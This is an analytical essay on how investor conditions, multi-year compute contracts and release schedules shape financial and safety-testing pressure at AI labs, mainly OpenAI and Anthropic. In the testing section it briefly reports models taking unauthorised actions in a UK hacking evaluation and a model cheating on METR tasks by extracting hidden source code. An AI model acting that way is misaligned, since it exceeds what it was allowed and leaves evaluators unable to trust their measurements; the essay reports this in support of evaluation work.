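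Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relays a report that a milestone attached to the investment was artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's Sarah Friar described AGI as agents being able to do "the majority of economically valuable human work," according to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI’s mega raise tests how much AI hype money can buy*. The contract may define it differently. GeekWire read Sam Altman's remark, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," as a sign that the deal had no AGI clause. But a deal that releases money when AGI is reached doesn't stop at that point, so the remark hardly contradicts the report.

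OpenAI had to tell Amazon within two business days of reaching the milestone, and either company could take a dispute to court in Delaware. The public text doesn't show whether anyone else had to confirm that OpenAI had reached it. If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI could receive up to $35 billion for building a system that could do most work, even if it hadn't shown that the system was safe.

Amazon paid in full even though neither event had happened. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion by July 31, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Amazon gave no reason. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. The new terms allowed Amazon to supply OpenAI with cloud services.

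By then, OpenAI had missed its monthly revenue targets several times, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Next Web. Amazon paid early even though OpenAI was growing more slowly than planned, apparently because Amazon could now sell it more computing power. The payment also removed one of OpenAI's reasons to go public quickly. Six weeks later, Altman called a listing "ill-advised", although market conditions could also explain that.

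In 2025, SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise its for-profit business by the end of the year. This gave executives a deadline for deciding who would control the company, and the deadline could be costly to miss. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to the reorganisation, which it completed in October 2025.

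The conditions on Anthropic's funding concern the size of its business. Google invested $10 billion in April 2026 and promised up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that contracts attached to Anthropic's S-1 let Google tie this money to revenue targets, but the figures are redacted. Alphabet's accounts suggest that Google had paid about $10 billion of the $30 billion by the end of June, according to 金融界's *谷歌(GOOGL.US)所持Anthropic股份估值飙升至1240亿美元 助推二季度利润首破千亿大关* (2026). The early targets may have been easy, or Google may not have insisted on them.

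Google also had the right to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic stock at the public offering price, and any purchase would reduce the funding left under a linked agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

Anthropic's access to Amazon's $20 billion facility depends mostly on Amazon, because the money becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic can therefore draw more as it receives more compute and needs more money to pay for it. At the end of June, $15 billion remained.

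A condition puts less pressure on a lab that can manage without the money. When Anthropic filed its S-1, it held more than six times as much money as Google had left to pay it. Amazon's $35 billion mattered more to OpenAI, which was still making large losses.

### The absence of safety conditions

No known condition makes an investor's payment depend on safety work. The readable parts of Amazon's contract with OpenAI do not require a particular safety test, an outside evaluation or compliance with a safety framework. Other parts are blacked out, including the description of an event that could suspend Amazon's duty to pay, and the companies' main cloud agreement is private. The blacked-out parts or the private agreement could contain a safety condition, but a company that had agreed to one would probably want people to know.

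A serious accident could still have cost OpenAI the money. Before a listing, Amazon could refuse to buy if OpenAI's statements about its business were no longer true and the inaccuracies were serious enough to have a "Material Adverse Effect." An accident that led to ruinous lawsuits might qualify. This condition protects Amazon once something has gone wrong and gives OpenAI a reason to avoid accidents big enough to damage the business, but it doesn't fund any particular precaution.

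The attorneys general asked for safety protections when they reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI agreed that a safety committee of its nonprofit would keep the power to halt a model's release. SoftBank's deadline had brought OpenAI to the negotiation, but the attorneys general obtained this promise.

### Rewarding what can be measured

Revenue and capacity are easier to write into a contract than safety. In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this kind of problem, in which people have several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them well. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for example, they may spend less time on things the tests don't cover.

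A simplified version of their model shows how this could happen at a lab. Managers put effort *g* into growth and *s* into safety. Investors reward each unit of growth effort with *α*. Managers also get a benefit *b* from each unit of safety effort, because they care about it or want a good reputation. Their cost of effort is ½(*g*² + *s*²) + *cgs*, where *c* is between 0 and 1 and measures how much work on one task makes the other harder. The managers do best by choosing:

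**growth effort = (*α* − *cb*) / (1 − *c*²)**

**safety effort = (*b* − *cα*) / (1 − *c*²)**

If *c* is 0.5 and both rewards are 1, managers put 0.67 units of effort into each task. If investors then raise the reward for growth to 1.5, growth effort doubles to 1.33 and safety effort halves to 0.33, although the managers care about safety as much as before.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who values the unmeasured task may do better by weakening the reward for the measured one or by giving the tasks to different people. Labs already have separate safety teams, but this solves only part of the problem because the same executives set budgets and release dates for everyone.

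The result holds only if the tasks compete with each other. When *c* is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and a bigger reward for growth increases work on both. An example is testing that finds bugs customers would also have hated. More money can also reduce the competition for staff, since a lab can hire extra testers instead of borrowing engineers from its product teams, but it doesn't reduce the competition for time before a release.

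The simple model also assumes that safety effort does nothing for the measured result. In practice a safety failure could drive away customers or delay a listing. Suppose each unit of safety effort adds *q* units to the growth that investors reward, by preventing such failures. Then:

**safety effort = (*b* + *qα* − *cα*) / (1 − *c*²)**

A bigger reward for growth now increases safety effort if *q* is greater than *c*, and reduces it if *q* is smaller. So the conditions help safety where failures would reduce revenue enough, and soon enough, to outweigh the competition for time and staff.

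For some failures, *q* is probably high. If a model leaks a customer's data or deletes its files, the customer will notice quickly and may leave. For rare disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, *q* is probably low. The lab would most likely meet its revenue target before anything happened, and other people would suffer most of the harm. Research on controlling much more capable future models also does little for this year's revenue. I therefore expect revenue conditions to favour reliability and customer security over work on rare or distant dangers.

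Safety can be partly measured, though. An investor could hold back a tranche until outside evaluators had spent a month testing a lab's newest model, and both sides could easily check that the testing had happened. The lab might choose lenient evaluators or train the model to do well on their tests, but revenue targets can be gamed too. Measurement problems alone therefore don't explain why no investor is known to have set such a condition.

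### Investors who also sell to the lab

Some investors earn money from a lab's spending as well as from its shares. Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and announced the same day that OpenAI would use two gigawatts of capacity from Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The two deals were linked, so Amazon would not have to invest the unpaid portion if the companies' collaboration agreement ended. Microsoft, another shareholder, received about half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

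A supplier can be willing to pay more for a lab's shares than other investors if the lab spends the investment on the supplier's products. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion, and the lab spends all of it on that company's cloud. If the cloud company keeps 35 cents of each dollar as profit, it gets $3.5 billion back, so the shares cost it a net $6.5 billion. It could pay about 54% more per share than an ordinary investor and do equally well. The supplier has this advantage only if the lab would otherwise have bought its computing capacity elsewhere.

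Rijo reports that Broadcom, which supplies chips to Anthropic, has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for leased chips. Interest is 9% a year and Anthropic adds it to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period.

Suppliers' shares in the labs have also become very valuable. Amazon (2026) reported a second-quarter operating profit of $16.6 billion from its cloud business, about a third of its paper gain on Anthropic shares in the same quarter. The labs' use of Trainium chips also helps Amazon compete with Nvidia. Cloud companies sell the labs' models to their own customers too. EconoTimes reports that their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

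Suppliers gain when people use more AI, but they have less reason to hurry any one lab. Amazon owns about 5% of OpenAI as well as its stake in Anthropic. If Anthropic delayed a model and customers switched to OpenAI, Amazon could recover some of the lost business. It would lose much more if every lab slowed down together, which is the only kind of slowdown Anthropic has said it would join.

Anthropic says its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, so its suppliers have little formal power to object. Their contracts protect them instead by requiring Anthropic to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the cloud capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

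## Multi-year compute contracts as fixed obligations

The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are less than a third of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has agreed to spend, mostly on compute. A lab that dislikes the share price can delay selling shares, but its compute payments still come due. How much pressure this creates depends on how much of the total the lab could cancel and how long its cash would last if revenue fell short of expectations.

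### How a compute contract works

A lab usually signs a compute contract long before the capacity exists. Suppose a lab reserves a data centre for five years at $10 billion a year. The supplier buys the chips, secures electricity and constructs the buildings, then delivers the capacity in blocks. The lab starts paying for each block when it is delivered. If half the capacity is delivered in January 2028 and the rest in July, the lab owes $7.5 billion for 2028 instead of $10 billion.

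Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, which means the lab owes a minimum even if it leaves the chips idle. A cloud contract can enforce the minimum through a true-up, a payment that covers any gap between the minimum and what the lab used. If the minimum is $10 billion and the lab uses $7 billion of computing, it pays a true-up of $3 billion, which makes each hour it used cost 43% more than the agreed rate.

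Anthropic's contract with Google runs to July 2033 and its contract with Amazon to April 2036, and both include a true-up, as Sean reports. Anthropic can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel any block that Microsoft hasn't delivered, but neither contract lets Anthropic leave because it has too few customers.

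Anthropic also leases chips and buildings. Under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and facilities, and Anthropic rents the computing equipment for five years. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic keeps some flexibility by reserving the buildings early and delaying chip orders "until our specific compute needs are more certain." Building leases can commit a lab for much longer than chip leases. Cape Fear Advisors found a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky, and the first chips installed there will be obsolete long before it ends.

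### Debt raised against the contracts

Suppliers often borrow to build, and lenders rely on the lab's promise to pay. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic project. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's AI chips. A company set up for the deal borrows from investors led by funds that Apollo manages, buys racks of chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the investors, who have a claim on the racks if the rent stops.

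Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of this debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest portion, $24 billion, but wanted 8.5% on another $4.5 billion that has no such backing and that the borrower repays last. At 8.5%, the $24 billion would cost $660 million more a year, so Broadcom's promise and the earlier repayment together save at most that much on it. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centres at five sites. Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover some of the rent if Fluidstack can't.

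This kind of borrowing lets a lab order far more compute than it could buy. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project in November 2025. The debt probably also makes the contracts' terms harder to relax. A supplier that owned its chips outright might accept lower rent for a year to keep a good customer, but one that owes lenders a fixed sum has much less room to do so.

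### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to the amended S-1 figures that EconoTimes reports. Nearly all of the remaining $449 billion is due between 2031 and 2045.

Press reports gave much lower totals, starting with the $389.9 billion in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The higher figures include Mowshowitz's rough total and the one in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The totals differ mainly because they count different things.

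| Total ($bn) | Reported by | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 389.9 | Kahn | Cloud contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX |
| 475 | Kahn | Cloud contracts with all major partners |
| 542–567 | Forlini | $417bn of contracts, plus extra Google chips at an estimated price |
| up to 750 | Kahn | Cloud contracts and chip leases |
| about 800 | Mowshowitz | A rough total from the first filing |
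| 895.4 | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, as of the November 2 amendment |
| 900.9 | EconoTimes | The same, as of the November 10 amendment |

The lowest figure equals the sum of $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceX. Forlini's total seems to exclude the Anthropic Direct leases, but it includes $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its own total. Anthropic's $900.9 billion is the best figure for what it has signed. Anthropic could still spend more than that. *L'IPO d'Anthropic* (Souissi, 2026) counts $150 billion to $175 billion of further arrangements with no fixed price.

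Only part of the $900.9 billion is firm. In the November 2 version, $213.8 billion came from deals that someone could already terminate or that depended on a condition, such as the supplier finding finance or a site. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes, for example, that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment disappears if the cloud company Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. By the middle of November, according to Souissi, this sum had fallen to $186.2 billion, while the total had risen slightly. The firm part therefore grew from about $682 billion to $715 billion in roughly two weeks.

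The conditions offer almost no relief in the short run. In that version of the filing, $69.8 billion was due in the first year, and only $4.3 billion of it was conditional. If Anthropic's revenue fell next spring, it would still owe about 94% of that year's total.

Either side can end SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, which complicates this division. The earliest dates for giving notice are in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could be out of both contracts by the end of May. Staying until September would cost about $12 billion more at the full rate. That is well above $4.3 billion, so those later months can't be treated as conditional in the filing. If they are treated as firm, the amount Anthropic can't avoid paying is well below $715 billion.

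### Revenue without long contracts

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. Businesses that pay by use supplied about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, Kahn reports, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contractually committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which would cover less than two months of Anthropic's compute obligations for the coming year.

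In its S-1, Anthropic explained how it would generate the cash to meet its commitments: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." It also expects its growth rate to decline. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the sentence alone doesn't prove that executives feel pressured. But the size of the commitments makes it hard to dismiss as boilerplate.

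Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year deals with fixed minimums. Its revenue is also fairly spread out. Sacra, which researches private companies, found that no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the top five together accounted for about 25%. Losing one big customer would still hurt, and all of them could be tempted to leave at once if a rival released a better model.

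Cape Fear Advisors cite an estimate in the filing that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who had violated its usage policy. Removing such customers costs Anthropic more when it still has to pay for the compute they were using.

### How long the money would last

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion in the amended filing, slightly more than the press first reported. If revenue had stayed at that level for a year, the total of $67.8 billion wouldn't have covered the $70.7 billion due under the contracts, even if Anthropic had spent nothing on anything else.

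But growth did not stop in September. Cape Fear Advisors projected revenue for the following four quarters in two ways. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate of 47%, it will total $193.6 billion. If the growth rate instead keeps shrinking by about two-thirds a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, to 15% and then 5%, revenue will total $81.7 billion. Even the lower total would cover the contracts, but it would leave only $11 billion for everything else.

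In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs were $9.86 billion for compute and about $7.7 billion for everything else, including a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, non-compute costs come to about $22.6 billion a year at that quarter's rate.

Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then announced that it had received $117.6 billion from its listing, or about $117 billion after costs (Anthropic, 2026). The total, about $249 billion, is three and a half times the coming year's obligations.

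However, the obligations will grow. A steady increase of 25% a year fits the totals in the filing, and at that rate $249 billion would last about two years and ten months if Anthropic had no revenue and no other costs. It has a lot of both, so the next table, in billions of dollars, gives a more useful test. It assumes that growth follows the slow path and then stops, that Anthropic signs no new contracts, and that its other costs hold steady.

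| Period | Contract payments | Revenue | Other costs | Cash left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year to September 2027 | 71 | 82 | 23 | 237 |
| Year to September 2028 | 88 | 84 | 23 | 210 |
| Year to September 2029 | 111 | 84 | 23 | 161 |
| Year to September 2030 | 138 | 84 | 23 | 84 |
| October to December 2030 | 43 | 21 | 6 | 56 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic could pay its bills until the end of 2030 even if its revenue barely grew after 2026. The calculation excludes interest on the cash and about $67 billion that Broadcom, Amazon and Google have offered to lend or invest. It also counts every conditional contract as firm. If revenue instead fell immediately to half its current level, the cash would run out towards the end of 2029.

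The starting figure is uncertain. *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (Phillips, 2026) estimates that Anthropic will have roughly $200 billion after the listing, perhaps because it assumes a smaller offering. Starting from $200 billion, Anthropic would have only about $7 billion left at the end of 2030.

The weakest assumption is that Anthropic will sign nothing new. Its total commitments rose by $5.5 billion in the eight days between two amendments, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has ordered. A lab that stopped adding compute would probably fall behind on models and start losing the revenue that the table holds constant. Still, Anthropic could keep paying through a slow quarter or even a slow year. It needs much less growth to meet the contracts it has signed so far than to justify its share price.

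### Amodei's planning rule

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen. For example, a lab that sees a one-in-ten chance of revenue below $20 billion next year would make sure it could pay its bills with $20 billion, even if it expects $40 billion.

A standard model of ordering under uncertainty shows how cautious this is. A shop that sells newspapers has to order them before it knows how many people will come. Say that each paper too few costs it *u* and each paper too many costs it *o*. It should keep ordering until the chance that demand falls below its order reaches:

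***p* = *u* / (*u* + *o*)**

If the two mistakes cost the same, the shop should order for the middle case. Ordering for the 10th percentile makes sense only if each unneeded paper costs nine times as much as each missing one. Applied to compute, the rule implies that Anthropic fears unused capacity far more than turning customers away. That is reasonable if too much capacity could bankrupt it. (Amodei was talking about the ability to pay, so Anthropic may not set its orders exactly this way.)

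In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded the compute capacity that Anthropic had reserved. It spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than long-term ones, according to the S-1. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The donation charge accounts for much of that change, but Anthropic also paid much more for compute because it had ordered cautiously.

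It plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open. This will improve its margins and make more of its compute costs fixed.

Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has kept to the rule, because the 10th percentile depends on the company's own forecast. After a few years of tenfold growth, even its low case may have assumed fast growth. Amodei also described the rule before Anthropic signed most of its current contracts, including those with Google, Amazon and SpaceX. The table of cash and payments above is better evidence of caution than the interview, and the caution it shows comes mostly from investors' money.

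### OpenAI's smaller total

In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported that by February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The $665 billion reported in July is for chip and data-centre commitments.

OpenAI's later plan covers fewer years than its 2025 total, which also included non-binding agreements such as a letter of intent with Nvidia for ten gigawatts of data centres. The $800 billion difference therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cancelled that much in contracts. A lab can drop an announced plan without owing anyone, but it owes a take-or-pay minimum even if it doesn't use the compute. OpenAI hasn't published the equivalent of Anthropic's S-1, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $665 billion is subject to such minimums.

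OpenAI has committed to spend $665 billion on compute, about 13 times its run-rate revenue of $50 billion. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion, also about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Under Anthropic's accounting, OpenAI's ratio would be closer to nine. But OpenAI has only a little over half as much cash as Anthropic and is spending it quickly, so it is much more likely to need another funding round to pay for compute it has already ordered.

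### SpaceX as builder and landlord

SpaceX builds data centres for xAI's models and rents capacity to Anthropic, one of xAI's main rivals. Under their first agreement, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. More deals followed until October 2026, and once all the capacity is delivered, the rent will come to about $3.1 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

SpaceX's accounts show that one unnamed customer paid it $5.03 billion in the third quarter, 34.5% of its revenue. Bloomberg reported that the customer is Anthropic. The sum is close to what Anthropic spent on short-term compute that quarter.

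SpaceX spends heavily on building data centres before it knows how well xAI's models will sell. Rent from Anthropic reduces that risk because the data centres can earn money even if few people pay for xAI's products. An xAI executive who wanted to delay a model would therefore have a better argument than one at a lab whose chips earn nothing unless its own models sell. But the rent could stop after three months' notice, and Cape Fear Advisors expect SpaceX to be the first supplier that Anthropic would drop. SpaceX would then have to find another tenant for the expensive chips or give them to xAI.

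The short notice is also a danger to Anthropic. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering work and slower service. If SpaceX ended the contract, it would also deprive a competitor of compute while it had customers to serve. But SpaceX would lose a third of its revenue, which probably protects Anthropic better than the contract does.

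### Lenders and the wider financial system

In August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to limit frontier compute soon. Investors had been willing to lend against Anthropic's payments when it was much smaller, and each completed deal would give later lenders more confidence.

The mood had worsened by October 25, when Musk wrote that "debt markets have almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue apart from AI data centres. Musk owns a competing supplier with other sources of revenue, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But a week later Anthropic added a warning to its S-1 that some suppliers depend on outside finance and might deliver capacity late, at a higher price, or not at all.

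According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the Bank warned in late November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque," which made stress in one area more likely to spread. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

The Anthropic project that Epoch AI studied shows how one lab's financial trouble could spread to others. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the company that owns the racks would have no income to repay its lenders. Broadcom would have to take over the lease or help sell the racks, then cover losses of up to a reported $29 billion. Many racks might reach the market at once, just as demand for them fell. Other labs would find it harder to borrow, even if their own customers were still paying.

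A lab can also be hurt, through no fault of its own, when a supplier can't borrow and its data centre is finished late or not at all. The lab is then free of that obligation, but it may have to buy short-term compute at a high price or ration what it has among customers, training and research.

### What a fixed bill does to the cost of delay

Multi-year compute contracts matter because they change what a lab loses when sales are lower than expected. They give the lab no direct reason to release a model in March rather than June, because the bill is the same in both months.

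Suppose a lab needs 30 cents of compute to earn a dollar from customers. If it pays for compute by the hour, losing a dollar of sales costs it only 70 cents, because it also buys less compute. Under a take-or-pay contract, it loses the whole dollar. A delay that drives customers away then costs 43% more, unless the lab can use the idle chips productively, for example in research.

Delaying a model release hurts a lab far more if it is short of cash, because lower sales may force it to raise money on bad terms. For now, this risk is small for Anthropic. If it expected revenue to grow 25% next quarter and a late model meant no growth, it would lose about $4 billion in revenue that quarter, less than 2% of its cash. The loss would keep growing if customers left for good. The same delay would hurt OpenAI more, because it has less cash and its investors are already reluctant.

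## Release schedules and the time left for safety testing

After training a model, a lab has to test it, fix any problems it finds and decide whether to release the model. Money can speed up some of this work, but the lab can finish the rest sooner only by doing less of it.

### From a trained model to a release

Testing begins before training ends. Labs save versions of a model along the way, called checkpoints, and give promising ones to testers. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic lists repeated evaluations of the model, followed by a decision about its safety level, which determines the safeguards it needs. (A system card is a lab's published account of how it tested a model and what protections it added.)

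| Step | What money can speed up | What still takes time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability tests | Running many tests at once | Long tasks, and working out what the results mean |
| Outside evaluation | Hiring more evaluators | Designing new experiments when something odd turns up |
| Fixes | Retraining | Finding the cause, then testing the changed model |
| Safeguards | Paying more people to attack them | Attacking again after each repair |
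| Sign-off | Very little | Reading the evidence and making a decision |

Extra computers help most when testers are looking for rare behaviour. In summer 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). With only ten runs, AISI would have had about a 43% chance of seeing no unauthorised actions. If a model does something once in a thousand runs, testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it, and a rich lab can do them all at once.

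People still have to interpret the results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, tried to estimate how long software tasks could get, in human working time, before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed half of them. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, but with almost no precision, because several of the long tasks then had no data. More runs of the same tests would not have settled which estimate to believe.

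Testers sometimes need time to develop new experiments before they can assess a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release in February 2026. Apollo gave no formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken a long time to develop. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, quotes this from Anthropic's system card.

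Safeguards need repeated testing. To prevent people from using GPT-5.5 for hacking, OpenAI monitored conversations, acted against individual users, and gave wider access to people it trusted. AISI and outside red teams then tried to defeat these protections. Labs can save time by reusing earlier work. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, with one change. A short schedule for a later model therefore doesn't always mean careless testing.

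### What a three-month delay costs

Suppose a lab's revenue grows by a fraction *g* each quarter, and a delay moves its whole path of growth back by one quarter. From then on, its revenue is always what it would have been a quarter earlier. If investors pay the same revenue multiple as before, the lab's value falls by the same proportion as its revenue:

**fall in value = 1 − 1/(1 + *g*)**

A lab like Anthropic has quarterly revenue of $17 billion and a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Assuming growth of 20% a quarter, its revenue would reach $20.4 billion next quarter if its new model is on time, but stay at $17 billion if the model is late. The delay would cost $3.4 billion that quarter and about $18 billion over the first year, and would lower the valuation by a sixth, or $250 billion.

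Anthropic could easily afford to lose $18 billion in revenue, which is about 7% of the cash it had after its listing. The pressure to release on time therefore comes much more from the share price than from any danger of running out of money.

The $250 billion estimate assumes that revenue grows 20% a quarter and the multiple never changes, which is doubtful. The shares would then double in a year, and nobody sure of that would sell them at today's price. Investors expect the multiple to fall as growth slows. If they want a return of 20% a year and believe the lab will reach the same position three months late, they lose only three months of that return, which is about 4.5%, or $67 billion.

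The formula is least believable when growth is fastest. Preliminary figures reported by Fortune (2026) imply that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 143% in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a three-month delay would cut the company's value by 59% under the formula, which is more than any sensible investor would mark it down for a late model.

A delay also rarely stops all growth, because customers keep using the existing models. But some may leave for a rival and never come back. The next table shows how much these possibilities matter for a company worth $1.5 trillion.

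| What the delay does | Fall in value |
| --- | --- |
| The lab reaches the same position three months late, and investors want 20% a year | $67bn |
| Half of the quarter's 20% growth is lost, with the same multiple | $125bn |
| All of the quarter's growth is lost, with the same multiple | $250bn |
| Customers leave, and the lab loses two quarters of growth | $458bn |

Even the smallest of these is more than three times the revenue lost in the first year, so the share price remains the bigger worry. But a lower share price isn't lost cash. If OpenAI raises $20 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1,250 billion, it sells about 1.6% of the company. At a valuation a sixth lower, it would sell about 1.9%. The extra 0.3% is worth roughly $3 billion, a small cost for a company that size. The fall would do more harm through staff pay and the other effects of a down round. A private lab that doesn't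 plan to raise money soon might have time to recover before anyone sets a new price.

Most disputes about testing concern a few weeks rather than three months. An extra week would cost this lab about $5 billion if investors penalized only the delay itself, or $21 billion if its valuation multiple stayed the same. Assuming a serious accident would halve the lab's value, the extra week would be worth it to shareholders if it cut the chance of such an accident by at least 0.7 percentage points at the lower cost, or 2.8 at the higher. The actual reduction would depend on the model, and nobody has measured it. Counting the harm to people outside the company would justify a longer delay.

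In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases.

### Complaints of rushed testing at OpenAI

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, according to three people quoted in a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the team that ran the tests describes the timing as "squeezed" in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

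Windows Central reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, admitted the launch was stressful but denied that the company had cut corners. The single week covered only part of the testing. Outside red teams had been testing versions of GPT-4o since early March, about ten weeks before the launch, but they continued until late June, after the model's release.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models, according to eight people whose accounts are summarised in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that the company used to allow months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and that one current tester called the new pace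 reckless.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This is a fair reply for tests a computer can score reliably, but a weaker one for tests like METR's, where the result depends on how people classify cheating. GPT-4's six months of testing may also be a misleading standard, because OpenAI released major models much less often then, and GPT-4 was a larger improvement over its predecessor than most later models have been.

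These accounts come mostly from anonymous people, some of whom were unhappy with their employer, but their number and consistency make the basic claim credible. The sources don't tie the rush to fundraising. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Its funding rounds were still small by today's standards, and it didn't raise $6.6 billion until five months later. The Financial Times story appeared eleven days after OpenAI announced its $40 billion round, so the practices it described were already in place when the round was announced.

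### Safety documents published late

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, with no system card or similar document. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly called this reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish a model card until late August. By then people had used Grok 4 for about six weeks without being able to see the results.

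xAI had raised $10 billion in shares and debt shortly before the launch. It therefore wasn't rushing to secure that money, although it may have wanted to show investors quick progress.

Google, which doesn't depend on investors for funding, also released a model before its safety documentation. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later, explaining that the earlier release was experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. Google's case suggests that competition or poor organisation alone can make a lab fall behind on safety documents. A late document is only indirect evidence about testing, since a lab may have done the tests and been slow to write them up.

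### Delays that labs chose and delays that governments imposed

OpenAI has sometimes delayed a release to allow more safety testing. In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed the company's first open-weight model in years, which anyone would be able to download and modify, and said he didn't know how long the additional safety tests would take. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5. METR reviewed the methods behind OpenAI's risk experiments on gpt-oss and published its recommendations along with OpenAI's response.

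OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model shows that executives can move a public date for safety reasons. The delay cost the company fairly little money, though, because it was going to give the model away. OpenAI also had an unusually strong reason to be careful, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

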